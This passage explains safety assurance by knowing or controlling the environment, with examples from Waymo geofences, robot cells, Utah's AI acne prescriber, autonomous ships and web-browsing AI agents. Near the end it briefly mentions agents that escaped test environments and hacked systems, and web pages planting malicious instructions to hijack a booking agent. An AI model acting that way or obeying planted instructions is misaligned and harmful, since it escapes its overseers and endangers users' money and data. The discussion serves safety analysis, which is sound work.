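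A geofence is a boundary on a digital map that limits where a vehicle's software may drive it. It gives the weakest control of the three because cyclists, roadworks and bad drivers can still appear inside it. But it keeps a robotaxi on mapped roads, and the company can also choose the hours and the weather in which the car runs. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that Waymo enters new cities with trials on closed courses, followed by phased testing on public roads.

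### What the designer still has to know

As in the sealed laboratory, control replaces a question about the whole environment with a smaller one, whether the barrier or rule will hold. If A is the environmental assumption and B is the statement that the barrier works, then

P(not A) ≤ P(not A given B) + P(not B).

The last term is the chance that the barrier fails. The term before it covers cases where the barrier works but the assumption is still false, perhaps because the danger was already inside. For the robot cell, A is the statement that nobody is within the arm's reach while the arm is moving. If the gate switch has one chance in 10,000 of failing during a year, and there is one chance in 1,000 that somebody restarts the arm with a technician in the cell, the bound is 0.0011. Most of that comes from the restart risk, which the technician's padlock removes, so a better switch would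 barely lower the bound.

Some cells have a light curtain in place of part of the fence. This is a row of light beams, and the arm stops when something interrupts them. The curtain has to stand far enough away for the arm to come to rest before a person can reach it. The minimum distance is

S = K × T + C,

where K is the speed at which people approach, T is the time the arm takes to stop after something breaks a beam, and C allows for an outstretched arm. Engineers commonly take K as 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk. If T is 0.5 seconds and C is 0.85 metres, the curtain must be at least 1.65 metres from the arm. If worn brakes lengthen the stopping time to 0.8 seconds, the required distance grows to 2.13 metres, and a curtain at 1.65 metres is too close. The designer has to know three numbers and keep checking one of them, but doesn't have to know who will walk in, or why.

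A designer who relies on a rule needs to know whether everyone present understands it and will follow it. On 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided in controlled airspace over Überlingen, in southern Germany, killing 71 people. The controller had told one crew to descend, while their aircraft's automatic collision-avoidance system told them to climb. They obeyed the controller. The other aircraft's system had told its crew to descend, so both aircraft descended. The rules at the time did not state clearly enough which instruction took priority. They now require pilots to follow the automatic system.

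A system that has to stay within its limits must also recognise them. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a self-driving car has to determine whether it is inside a permitted ODD, and that this determination needs its own assurance. Determining this is fairly easy when the limit is a line on a map, because the car can compare its position with the line. It is harder when the limit depends on conditions such as heavy rain or a recent lane closure.

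### Robotaxis inside their permitted areas

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death (about 3, where the human rate implies about 58) and 82% fewer causing any injury. Waymo produced these figures itself, but it bases them on crash reports that it must file with the federal road safety regulator, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that such comparisons require an operator's mileage, so researchers can't make them for companies that keep it private.

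The improvement varies with the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against 404 expected at the human rate. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, against 169 expected, and these made up nearly half of all their injury crashes. The totals include crashes regardless of fault, and a geofence can't prevent an inattentive driver from hitting a robotaxi from behind.

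Crash rates don't measure the other problems robotaxis cause. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found robotaxis disrupting emergency responses. In June 2022, more than half a dozen robotaxis stopped and blocked a San Francisco street for a couple of hours. That September, another stopped on streetcar tracks and held up 140 passengers until an employee moved it. The *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* (Thieme, Ramos and colleagues, 2023) describes both incidents as failures inside the operational design domain (ODD). Neither directly injured anyone, but they show that stopping is not always a safe fallback, since a blocked street can keep people from reaching a hospital.

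The same weakness appeared on a much larger scale on 20 December 2025, when nearly a third of San Francisco lost power. Fortune (2025) reported that the outage affected as many as 130,000 customers and that Waymo cars froze mid-ride. Dark traffic lights were within the cars' ODD. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request a confirmation check before they proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

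Smaller outages might not have revealed the problem, as a simple queue illustrates. Suppose staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive 5. If an outage raises this to 15, they can still keep up. If it raises it to 30, the queue grows by 10 a minute and reaches 300 after half an hour. Even if each car can cross a dark junction safely, hundreds of them requesting help together may overwhelm the staff. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that a company may find this hard to clear up if it treats each car as independent. Bloomfield and Rushby say that failures of this kind often come from drawing the boundary of "the system" too narrowly.

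Waymo responded by pausing the service and telling its cars to pull over and park. It then gave the cars more information about regional outages. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, who wants regulators to demand proof that the cars could also handle an earthquake. An earthquake would be a harder test because it could damage roads and cut the cars' connection to remote staff as well as causing a power outage.

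An operator can avoid some of these situations by choosing when the cars run, but only if it anticipates them. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after San Francisco's Independence Day fireworks. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) describes cars that ran out of power and needed towing, and one that drove over a lit firework with passengers inside. The date and place of a fireworks display are public, so Waymo could have kept its cars away. Waymo was better prepared for a storm on 18 November. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, the company had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, then paused the service as streets flooded. Even so, one car blocked a flooded intersection and the water disabled another.

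Regulators can also shrink the area where an autonomous system may operate. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off the state's freeways because its cars kept entering active construction zones. *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (ABC News, 2026) reports that three cars drove into one zone near Burlingame, despite earlier restrictions and corrective action. Another car tried to pass police vehicles that were setting up a blockade. Waymo noted that nobody was hurt, and restricted its freeway driving in other states too. The human benchmark in its safety figures excludes freeways, so those figures provide little evidence about this part of its service. The ban prevents Waymo's cars from encountering roadworks on California freeways, but it makes trips slower for passengers.

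Expanding the area has a cost of its own, because the existing record becomes less informative. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, considers how an insurer should estimate a robotaxi's crash rate in each city. The usual method is a weighted average,

estimate = Z × (the city's own rate) + (1 − Z) × (the average over all cities),

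where Z rises towards 1 as the city accumulates experience, and is higher when cities differ more from one another. Using 648 Waymo crashes over about 116 million miles in four urban areas, Jang found values of Z between 0.12 and 0.46. Every city's estimate therefore leaned more on the pooled record than on its own. For a city with no record at all, the insurer has to judge which existing cities it resembles, and distance is a poor guide. In Jang's example, downtown Phoenix has more in common with downtown Austin than with the suburbs of Phoenix. Jang trained a program to measure such similarities, but estimates that it would take data from about twelve cities to show that this improves the predictions. Each software release also changes the risk, so the evidence can go out of date even if the company never moves the geofence.

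### Operating domains for AI systems

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposes confining other kinds of AI to an operational design domain (ODD) too. Khlaaf argues that assessing a general-purpose model without one is intractable, because the model has too many possible uses and each brings its own risks. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against stated requirements, rather than a "generic" vehicle, and Khlaaf similarly wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a model.

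Khlaaf's ODD has five categories: the application, the people involved, the vector (the part of the system through which harm can arise, such as its training data or user interface), protected characteristics such as race and age, and the assets at stake. Assessors check combinations of these for hazards. In one example, the application is human health, the vector is training data and the protected characteristic is race. The hazard is that a program trained on too few images of darker skin misses skin cancers in patients with darker skin. Khlaaf rates the hazard's severity as "critical" and its likelihood as "probable", and leaves a column for measures to reduce the risk.

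The ratings are rough, and Khlaaf says that estimating the likelihood of such hazards is still an open problem. Writing an ODD also does not keep a system within it. A robotaxi's route planner can exclude every road outside the geofence, but a general-purpose model instructed to discuss only tax may still answer questions about explosives if a user finds the right wording. To turn the ODD into a control basis, the developer has to enforce it with something more predictable than the model, such as a fixed list of permitted outputs.

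Bloomfield and Rushby consider it infeasible to understand machine-learned components well enough to assure them directly, so they surround those components with guards, which are simpler systems that can intervene. Ideally a guard uses only conventional engineering. If it relies on the same AI perception as the main system, it will miss any pedestrian that perception misses. But a simple guard in a car tends to intervene crudely, for instance by braking hard for an empty cardboard box.

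Bloomfield and Rushby's remedy is to divide the ODD into "micro-ODDs", each with a guard suited to it. In dense traffic, the guard might be a forward-looking radar linked to the emergency brake. On a highway, it might be a longer-range camera that uses conventional image processing and slows the car. A detector identifies which micro-ODD the car is in and selects the guard. Safety then depends on the detector, but they think its task is simple enough that engineers might build it without AI. That is plausible for telling a traffic jam from an open highway, because the speed and spacing of nearby vehicles are easy to measure. Telling a closed lane from an open one seems harder, judging by Waymo's construction-zone incidents.

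### AI prescribing in Utah

A medical trial in Utah applies several limits of this kind to one AI system. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes the pilot, which began on 5 October and lets an AI from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, and physicians check its work less closely as the number of patients grows.

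| Limit | What it makes true | What it costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acne only | Assessors can concentrate on one condition and the conditions that resemble it | Patients with any other complaint still need a doctor |
| A short list of topical treatments | The AI cannot prescribe the stronger acne drugs that patients take as pills | Patients with severe acne, who often need those drugs, get little help |
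| A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients | No prescription reaches these patients on the AI's decision alone | The AI saves little of the physician's time |
| A physician reviews decisions afterwards, up to the 500th patient | A physician can find errors and correct the treatment, though the patient may have started it | The physician still has cases to review |
| A physician checks a weekly sample after that | Common errors come to light sooner or later | Little physician time, but rare errors can go unnoticed for a long while |

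The list of treatments does the most to limit harm. Isotretinoin, a pill for severe acne, can cause serious birth defects. If the software that issues prescriptions accepts only items on the list, the AI can't prescribe isotretinoin even if it reasons badly, and nobody has to understand the AI to be sure of this. But the list can't stop the AI from mistaking another condition for acne, for example rosacea, which can look similar. It also may not rule out every dangerous choice, since doctors advise against some topical acne treatments during pregnancy. For these risks, the safety case has to rely on the AI's accuracy and the physicians' checks.

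If physicians check the first 100 cases and find no serious errors, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the error rate at about 3%. After 500 cases without a serious error, the bound is about 0.6%. An error that affects one patient in 1,000 would still have a 61% chance of not appearing among those 500. That risk might be acceptable when an error usually causes irritated skin, but not when it could cause a birth defect. The short list limits how much harm a mistake can do, so a trial of 500 patients is informative enough to act on.

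The weekly samples provide weaker protection. Suppose a physician reads 20 prescriptions a week and recognises every error in them. An error that affects one prescription in 100 would then have an 18% chance of appearing in a given week's sample, and would take five and a half weeks to appear on average. The physicians also have to keep reading carefully, and one who has approved 90 good prescriptions in a row may not look closely at the next. Thieme and colleagues list complacency and excessive trust in automation among the reasons people fail to step in when a system needs them.

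Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. That list is much longer, but a renewal continues a drug that somebody has decided the patient should take. The state could accept weaker control over the choice of drug because it knew more about the patient.

### Confinement and general-purpose AI

General-purpose AI is valuable largely because its uses don't have to be decided in advance. The same model can check a contract and debug a program. A company that limits it to a single topic such as acne gives up most of this value and may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. The breadth also undermines the safety argument. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that engineers can anticipate the hazards of a system with a specific function by examining that function and where the system will operate. For a general-purpose model, engineers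 would have to consider every function and every place.

Khlaaf replies that it would be unproductive to assume that developers must first be able to evaluate a model for every conceivable task. Many valuable uses are narrow, and a general model can work inside a narrow system. When Claude planned routes on Mars, it could draw on whatever it had learned, but it could only produce a route for engineers to check. An acne prescriber can use broad medical knowledge to recognise that a rash is not acne, but can prescribe only what is on the list. Confinement can also remove hazards that come with the model. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a medical advice system, which has no need to query its language model about how to make chemical weapons, so its designers should make such queries impossible.

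The reply is convincing for uses where a developer can list the permitted outputs or somebody can check them before they take effect, though each use still needs its own assessment, which takes time and money. It is less convincing for AI agents, which choose their own steps and act on them. Agents have already escaped from test environments and hacked other systems, according to a Reuters report of December 2026. Bloomfield and Rushby class agents that make travel arrangements among the systems with specific functions, whose hazards engineers can anticipate. This seems optimistic because, although the task is narrow, an agent that books trips on the open web may come across pages written by anyone, and its developer cannot control what those pages contain.

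## How autonomous ships rely on traffic statistics and shared rules

Ships fall between spacecraft and fenced robots, because people have only partial knowledge of the sea and partial control over it. Oceanographers have good statistics on wind and waves, and tracking data shows where traffic is heaviest. But nobody can predict months ahead which storm or fishing boat a particular ship will meet.

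Forecasters describe a rough sea by its significant wave height H, which is roughly the average height of the highest third of the waves. In a standard simple model, the chance that any one wave is higher than h is

P = e^(−2(h/H)²).

About one wave in 3,000 is more than twice the significant wave height. In a three-hour storm with a wave every ten seconds, a ship has about a 30% chance of meeting at least one such wave. Shipbuilders can build the ship to survive it even though they can't predict when it will come.

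Several authorities share control over shipping. No state has sovereignty over the high seas, where a ship answers mainly to its flag state, the country that registers it. Within 12 nautical miles of the shore, the coastal state can regulate navigation, but foreign ships have a right of "innocent passage" as long as they don't threaten its peace or security. Ports can refuse entry or require a local pilot, and the master commands the ship. A harbour is therefore fairly close to a fenced factory cell in how tightly it is controlled, but nobody directs traffic in mid-ocean.

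### The standard collision estimate

Analysts estimate collisions in two steps. They calculate how many pairs of ships would collide if everyone kept going without taking evasive action, then multiply by the probability that evasion fails. Kaneko (2022) writes this as

F = N × P_c,

where F is the expected number of collisions, N is the number of "collision candidates" and P_c is the "causation probability". If a stretch of water has 10,000 candidates a year and P_c is 10⁻⁴, the expected number of collisions is one a year. If collisions occur independently, there is still a 37% chance of a year without any.

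The method dates from the 1970s. Friis-Hansen (2007), in *Basic Modelling Principles for Prediction of Collision and Grounding Frequencies*, describes how a researcher named MacDuff calculated the number of collisions in the Dover Strait as if every ship were "navigating blind". The result was far higher than the real number, and P_c was the correction that brought the two into line. Friis-Hansen also collects values of P_c from several studies. Multiplied by 10,000 candidates, some of them give:

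| Waters | Type of encounter | Expected collisions per 10,000 candidates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dover Strait, without traffic separation | Head-on | 5.18 |
| Dover Strait, with traffic separation | Head-on | 3.15 |
| Japanese straits | Head-on | 0.49 |
| Øresund, Denmark | Head-on | 0.27 |
| Japanese straits | Crossing | 1.23 |
| Dover Strait, without traffic separation | Crossing | 1.11 |
| Dover Strait, with traffic separation | Crossing | 0.95 |

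The values for crossings are all close to one, but those for head-on encounters differ by a factor of 19. Some of the difference comes from the calculation. MacDuff assumed ships were spread randomly across the strait, and a more realistic map of the traffic would change N and therefore P_c. Analysts usually adjust P_c until the estimate matches the local accident record. Visibility also affects P_c. The Japanese values come from waters where visibility was below 1 km about 3% of the time, and the researchers who measured them suggest multiplying them by eight where visibility is that low 10% to 30% of the time.

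Authorities can lower N by separating the traffic. Suppose 10,000 ships a year sail each way along a 20 km channel at 10 knots. Ships then meet about 25,000 times a year. If their positions across the channel follow bell curves, the chance that two meeting ships are on overlapping tracks is

P = Φ((B − μ)/σ) − Φ((−B − μ)/σ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, B is the ships' average breadth, μ is the distance between the centres of the two streams and σ is their combined spread. Take ships 25 metres wide, with each stream spread by 250 metres, so that σ is about 354 metres. If both streams use the middle of the channel, P is 5.6% and there are about 1,400 candidates a year. If a traffic separation scheme moves the streams 1,000 metres apart, P falls to 0.1% and there are about 26. With P_c at 0.5 × 10⁻⁴, the default that Friis-Hansen gives for head-on encounters, the expected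 rate drops from one collision in 14 years to one in nearly 800. The second figure is too optimistic, because a bell curve leaves out the ship that enters the wrong lane by mistake.

### Why the estimate does not carry over to autonomous ships

Friis-Hansen defines the causation probability (P_c) as the chance that the officer on watch does not react in time, so the published values describe crews. In one analysis he discusses, human failure accounts for three-quarters of P_c, and an officer falling asleep alone accounts for 60% of P_c. Friis-Hansen doubts that sleep matters so much in narrow waters, where officers tend to be alert. Software doesn't fall asleep, but it may fail to recognise a small wooden boat that an officer would spot.

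Even the layout of the bridge changes the estimate. Friis-Hansen's model gives 9 × 10⁻⁵ when two large ships with conventional bridges meet, and 3 × 10⁻⁵ when both have bridges designed for a single lookout. Replacing the bridge crew with an autonomous system could change the estimate by much more than this factor of three, in either direction.

A collision also usually requires both ships to fail to avoid each other. If each fails with probability q and the failures are independent, P_c = q², so a q of 1% gives the familiar 10⁻⁴, or one collision per 10,000 candidates. Two autonomous ships running the same software may misread a situation in the same way, just as the two identical units on Ariane 5 failed together. If they always fail together, P_c equals q, and 10,000 candidates would lead to 100 collisions. To bring that back to one, the software would have to fail a hundredth as often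 as a single crew.

When an autonomous ship meets a crewed one, P_c also depends on how the crew responds. *Decision-making while interacting with unmanned vessels* reports that navigators reacted differently to autonomous and conventional ships in the same situation. The researchers compared reaction times, changes of course and speed, and how close the ships came. The differences were larger among participants with less training. *Navigator Responses to Safety Challenges in Autonomous Maritime Systems* offers preliminary evidence that navigators also change how they make decisions and divide their attention when another vessel behaves unexpectedly. Both results are reasons to expect the old value of P_c to change even for the crewed ship, but neither shows whether collisions would become more or less common.

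Supporters of autonomy often point out how many accidents involve human error. Rajabally and Wylie, in *Maritime Autonomy and Safety at Sea*, cite European figures in which the human element influenced 81% of the contributing factors in accidents between 2014 and 2021. However, accident records omit accidents that crews prevented. Twomey (2025), in *Socio-Technical Considerations for the Maritime Autonomous Infrastructure*, accepts that a ship with nobody aboard cannot injure crew, but considers the broader claim that autonomy makes shipping safer unverified because there is very little historical data on crewless ships.

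One response is to assess the risk without a probability. Rajabally and Wylie describe a tool, commissioned by the European Maritime Safety Agency, in which assessors rate how severe the worst outcome would be and how effective the safeguards against it are. The assessors don't have to invent a failure rate for new software, but they also can't say how many collisions to expect.

### What the collision regulations make predictable

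All ships on the high seas must follow the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs). When two powered ships meet head-on, both turn to starboard (the right). When they cross, the ship that has the other on its starboard side gives way, and the other "stands on", keeping its course and speed. An overtaking ship keeps clear of the one it is passing.

A shared rule helps even when either choice would be safe if both ships made it. If two ships approach head-on and each turns left or right at random, half the time they turn towards the same side of the channel and are still in danger. If the rule is to turn to starboard, and each ship does so with probability c and turns to port otherwise, the chance of this is 2c(1 − c), or about 2% when c is 99%. Each master needs to know only that the other probably follows the rules.

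The COLREGs are a weak form of control, because nobody at sea can force another ship to turn. Flag states can discipline officers and courts can divide the blame, but only after an incident. Violations of the COLREGs were the largest contributing factor in an analysis of 513 reported collisions cited in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025). An autonomous ship therefore has to cope with ships that break the rules as well as follow the rules itself.

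Programming a ship to follow the collision regulations (COLREGs) is hard. *Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13-17* (2019) points out that the rules were written for people and contain few numbers. A ship must act "in ample time" and with regard to "good seamanship", and its turn must be large enough for the other ship to notice. Norton Rose Fulbright's *The collision regulations and autonomous shipping* gives "the ordinary practice of seamen" as another standard that relies on human interpretation. Much of the meaning of these phrases comes from court judgments, training and local custom. For example, an experienced master may keep well clear of a group of fishing boats because they could turn suddenly while hauling in their nets. Programmers would have to think of this case and many others before they could code them.

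Timing causes trouble even in an ordinary crossing. The stand-on ship must at first hold its course. It may act once it becomes apparent that the other ship isn't giving way, and it must act once the other ship can no longer avoid a collision alone. Two ships crossing at right angles, each at 15 knots, approach one another at about 21 knots, so they have eight and a half minutes from 3 nautical miles apart and under three minutes from 1 mile. If the software on the give-way ship is set to turn at 2 miles, but the stand-on ship's master loses patience at 3, the master may turn just as the software starts its own manoeuvre.

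Porathe, in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS) and the COLREGS*, asks whether regulators need to define words such as "early" and "substantial" with specific distances and angles. Numbers would be easy to code and would let other crews predict when an autonomous ship will act. But half a mile may be plenty of room between two harbour ferries and too little between two loaded tankers, so a single figure would often be wrong. If regulators leave the words undefined, each developer has to choose its own numbers, and other crews may not know what they are.

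### The operational envelope and the fallback state

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first code for autonomous ships, the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026). The code is voluntary, took effect on 1 July 2026, and applies to cargo ships with autonomous or remotely operated functions, including ships with people on board. The IMO plans to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032, according to its *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026). *IMO MSC 111* (2026), a summary by the ship certification company DNV, gives 2032 as the earliest date and notes that the IMO may revisit it.

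Under IMO's Code, every autonomous ship should have an operational envelope, a written description of what the ship can do and its limits. It covers the geographic area, weather, traffic, radio coverage and the division of tasks between people and software. A traffic limit might be a maximum number of ships within six nautical miles. Each system on the ship also has its own ODD, as a robotaxi does, and should be able to detect whether it is operating within that ODD.

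A system can leave its ODD without taking the ship outside its envelope. Suppose fog blinds the cameras, but the ship can still navigate safely by radar at a lower speed. The Code calls this a degraded state. If the radar then fails, the ship can no longer stay within its envelope and should enter a fallback state that the designers chose and tested in advance. If the fallback doesn't work, the crew or remote operators turn to a contingency plan. Depending on the risk assessment, the ship may need more than one independent fallback state available at all times.

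Stopping is a less obvious fallback for a ship than for a delivery robot. A loaded tanker may need several kilometres to stop, and then it drifts unless it can anchor or use its engines to hold position. In a busy shipping lane, a stationary ship is also an obstacle. Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023), in *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS*, explain that the word "fallback" is deliberate, because the state must not carry an intolerable risk but generally does not have the lowest possible risk.

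The Code's overall standard is the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship". This is difficult to demonstrate because, as Twomey observes, the IMO's rules do not clearly define an acceptable level of safety, so a developer has no agreed figure to aim for. A rate of one collision per 10,000 candidates could serve as a benchmark for collisions, but it does not cover fires, groundings or flooding.

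### Human oversight and constrained autonomy

IMO's Code makes a human master responsible for the ship at all times, whatever mode it is operating in, and says the master must have the means to intervene. The override should be simple to use and independent of the system it controls. The master can work from a remote operations centre on land, but should be on board if other people are. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one may be responsible at a time, and each needs enough time to understand the situation before taking over. If software draws up the route, the master has to approve it.

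Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, sees a contradiction in the Code, which defines an autonomous function as one that works without human intervention but also requires human oversight and control. Friedman therefore questions whether any function could be completely autonomous in practice. Friedman worked from a late draft, but the adopted text keeps both provisions.

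Rødseth and Wennersberg offer a way to reconcile them, which they call constrained autonomy. The software is in sole control only while it can be sure of giving the operator enough warning to take over. They express the condition as

T_DL > T_MR,

where T_DL is the shortest time ahead for which the software can reliably predict that it won't need help, and T_MR is the longest time the operator needs to understand the situation and take control. While the condition holds, the operator is free to do other things. When it stops holding, the operator has to pay continuous attention, even if the software can still steer.

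Two ships approaching head-on at 15 knots each get half a nautical mile closer every minute. If the operator needs one minute to get ready, the software has to recognise the problem at least half a mile before the point where someone must act. If the crew is asleep and needs 20 minutes, the distance is 10 miles. Rødseth and Wennersberg think this may be feasible on the open sea in fair weather, with a good long-range radar. But the radar shows only where the other ship is now. To predict the next 20 minutes, the software has to assume that the other ship will hold its course or follow the COLREGs, so the condition itself includes an assumption about the environment.

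The operator's response time is uncertain too. Rødseth and Wennersberg consider it very likely that someone in a remote centre could take over in less than a minute, partly because car drivers in one experiment may have needed only seven seconds. But a driver is already in the car and looking at the road, whereas a remote operator may be responsible for up to six ships. If two ships raise alerts at once, one has to wait, as Waymo's cars did during the San Francisco power cut. Under IMO's Code, adding a second ship to a remote centre may mean reviewing the assumptions behind its approval.

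Friedman also notes that an autonomous ship's sensors might unintentionally collect information that affects a coastal state's security when the ship is near the coast. The state could then argue that the ship's passage is not innocent, so an operator who has planned a route through those waters can't be certain of being allowed to use it.

### What ship trials have shown

Most trials have taken place in waters the operator knows well. The Finnish car ferry *Falco* made a demonstration crossing without human intervention in December 2018. The *Yara Birkeland*, a small electric container ship, carries fertiliser along a short stretch of the Norwegian coast. While it was being built, Porathe reported that it would start sailing autonomously in 2022, but it entered service that year with a crew on board. Rødseth and Wennersberg noted in 2023 that the *Yara Birkeland* and the ferries of the Norwegian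 grocery company ASKO were restricted to defined areas in relatively sheltered national waters. The ships therefore avoid ocean storms, and their operators have to satisfy only one state.

The *Mayflower Autonomous Ship*, a 15-metre research vessel, set out from England for the United States in 2022. Mechanical and electrical faults forced it to divert to the Azores and then to Halifax in Canada. Its navigation software may have worked well, but nobody was aboard to try to repair the faults at sea.

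A Japanese trial in 2022 came closer to normal commercial traffic. The container ship *Suzaku* sailed about 790 km from Tokyo Bay to Ise Bay and back, mostly under autonomous control. Orca AI, which supplied some of the software, reported 107 collision-avoidance manoeuvres. Even if all 107 had prevented a collision and the software had needed no help, the rule of three would put the upper bound on its failure rate at about 3%, or 300 times the usual P_c.

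Showing at 95% confidence that P_c is no higher than 10⁻⁴ takes about 30,000 collision candidates without a failure. Most avoidance manoeuvres don't count as candidates, because they give more room to a ship that would have missed anyway. If they all counted, 107 manoeuvres a voyage would supply enough candidates in about 280 voyages, which a small fleet could complete in a year or two. Developers can create any number of collision courses in a simulator, but then they have to decide how the simulated crews behave. IMO's Code recommends simulation before a full-scale test but does not accept it as a replacement.

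Barker, Groom and Hussain (2025), in *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy*, found that most autonomous vessels had relied on case-by-case approval within limited operational envelopes. They expect operators to expand those envelopes gradually. The new Code supports this with provisional certificates, which let a ship start work while testing continues, for a period and in an area that the flag state specifies. gCaptain (2026), a shipping news site, cautions that adopting the Code is not "a regulatory green light" for fleets of crewless ships to cross the oceans.

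### When someone interferes with satellite navigation

Ships find their position mainly from GPS and similar satellites, whose signals are very weak when they reach the sea. Someone with a transmitter can jam these signals by drowning them out, or spoof them by imitating them so that the receiver calculates a false position. Large ships also broadcast their positions to one another through the automatic identification system (AIS). AIS normally takes these positions from the satellite receiver, so interference can corrupt both a ship's own position and the positions it receives from others.

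On 10 May 2025 the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea near Jeddah. Windward, which analyses ship-tracking data, attributed the grounding to GPS jamming. On 17 June 2025 the tankers *Front Eagle* and *Adalynn* collided and caught fire off the United Arab Emirates, near the Strait of Hormuz, while interference was affecting hundreds of ships a day in the region. Two days earlier, tracking data had placed the *Front Eagle* on land in Iran. The Emirati authorities blamed a navigational misjudgement by one of the ships. Interference may have contributed, but nobody has shown that it caused the collision.

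Interference undermines the collision estimate because it affects many ships at once. In the stretch of water with 10,000 candidates a year and a P_c of 10⁻⁴, jamming that raised P_c to 1% on five days of the year would add about 1.4 collisions, bringing the yearly total from 1 to about 2.4. An analyst could allow for this if jamming always lasted five days a year, but the person operating the jammer decides how long it lasts, and 50 days would bring the total to nearly 15. Solar storms can also disrupt satellite signals, but their frequency doesn't depend on whether a war has started or an enemy tanker is passing.

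Conflict can also change the traffic. In May 2026 the IMO's safety committee called for help in evacuating ships and seafarers trapped in the Persian Gulf. Earlier traffic counts for the Strait of Hormuz are a poor guide to traffic in such conditions.

A human crew that distrusts its GPS can look out of the window, take bearings from a lighthouse or compare the radar picture with the chart. Designers can give an autonomous ship similar checks, but the software must be able to detect when instruments disagree and determine which one is right. Otherwise, spoofed GPS signals can defeat the ship's safeguards too. A ship using a false position can't detect whether it has left the area allowed by its operational envelope. If its fallback is to hold position by satellite, the false signals may steer it onto rocks.

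The IMO has also approved a successor to AIS, the VHF data exchange system, which ships may carry instead from 1 January 2028. It adds authentication, so that a receiver can check who sent a message. This makes it harder for an outsider to fake a ship, but it does not help when a real ship broadcasts the wrong position because of a spoofed satellite signal.

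## What is known and controlled when AI agents act on the open internet

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions over many steps through tools such as a browser or a command line. On the internet, some of its information comes from people who want to mislead it, much as a ship may receive spoofed satellite signals. The ship's crew can check a false position against radar or a lighthouse, but an agent that doubts a web page can usually compare it only with other web pages.

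### An agent that books a trip

Suppose a user asks an agent to research and book four nights in Lisbon for up to €1,500. The agent looks up flights, reads hotel pages and reviews, asks one hotel about late check-in, and pays. Anthropic warns that any page, document, advert or script a browser agent loads could carry malicious instructions. An attacker who influences the agent can then use it to fill in forms, click buttons and download files.

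The table marks each item from the developer's point of view. An item is "known" if the developer can predict it well enough to support an environmental assumption, and "controlled" if the developer can keep it within limits.

| The agent | Item | Status | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reads | Fares from an airline's booking interface | Known | The airline documents the interface, and the agent can check the price again before paying |
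| Reads | Hotel pages, reviews and adverts | Neither | Anyone may have written them, and they can change overnight |
| Reads | Harmful code in a downloaded brochure | Controlled | The developer doesn't know what the file contains, but an isolated viewer keeps the code away from the user's data |
| Deals with | The user | Neither | The developer can see the request but not the reason for it |
| Deals with | A hotel's booking chatbot | Neither | Another company runs it and can change it without notice |
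| Deals with | The card company | Known | It publishes its rules on refunds and disputed payments |
| Changes | The amount spent | Both | The agent pays with a card that has a €1,500 limit |
| Changes | The reservation | Known | The terms state when the user can cancel, but the airline or hotel sets them |
| Changes | Who has the traveller's passport details | Neither | Once the agent has sent them to a website, nobody can reliably get them back |

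The developer can change some of these marks. Limiting the agent to twenty approved travel companies gives the developer more control over what it reads, but the agent then can't book a guesthouse that takes reservations only on its own website. A separate program could hold the passport number and release it only to approved sites. The card company enforces the card limit whatever the agent reads, although the agent can still spend €1,500 on the wrong hotel.

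Engineers can anticipate some of this agent's mistakes, such as getting a date wrong or confusing currencies. But they neither know nor control most of what the agent reads. The same is true of the passport details, the item that could do the most lasting damage. For these items, a safety case has no sound basis for estimating P(not A), the probability that its environmental assumption is false.

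### Situations nobody has listed

Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) observe in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* that an autonomous system's environment may be underspecified or even unknown at design time, and that a written operational design domain (ODD) may not capture every scenario. They use one language model to generate unusual scenarios for testing the system in simulation, and a second to criticise them. A developer could generate awkward hotel websites in a similar way. This would uncover more failures, but it couldn't show that none remained.

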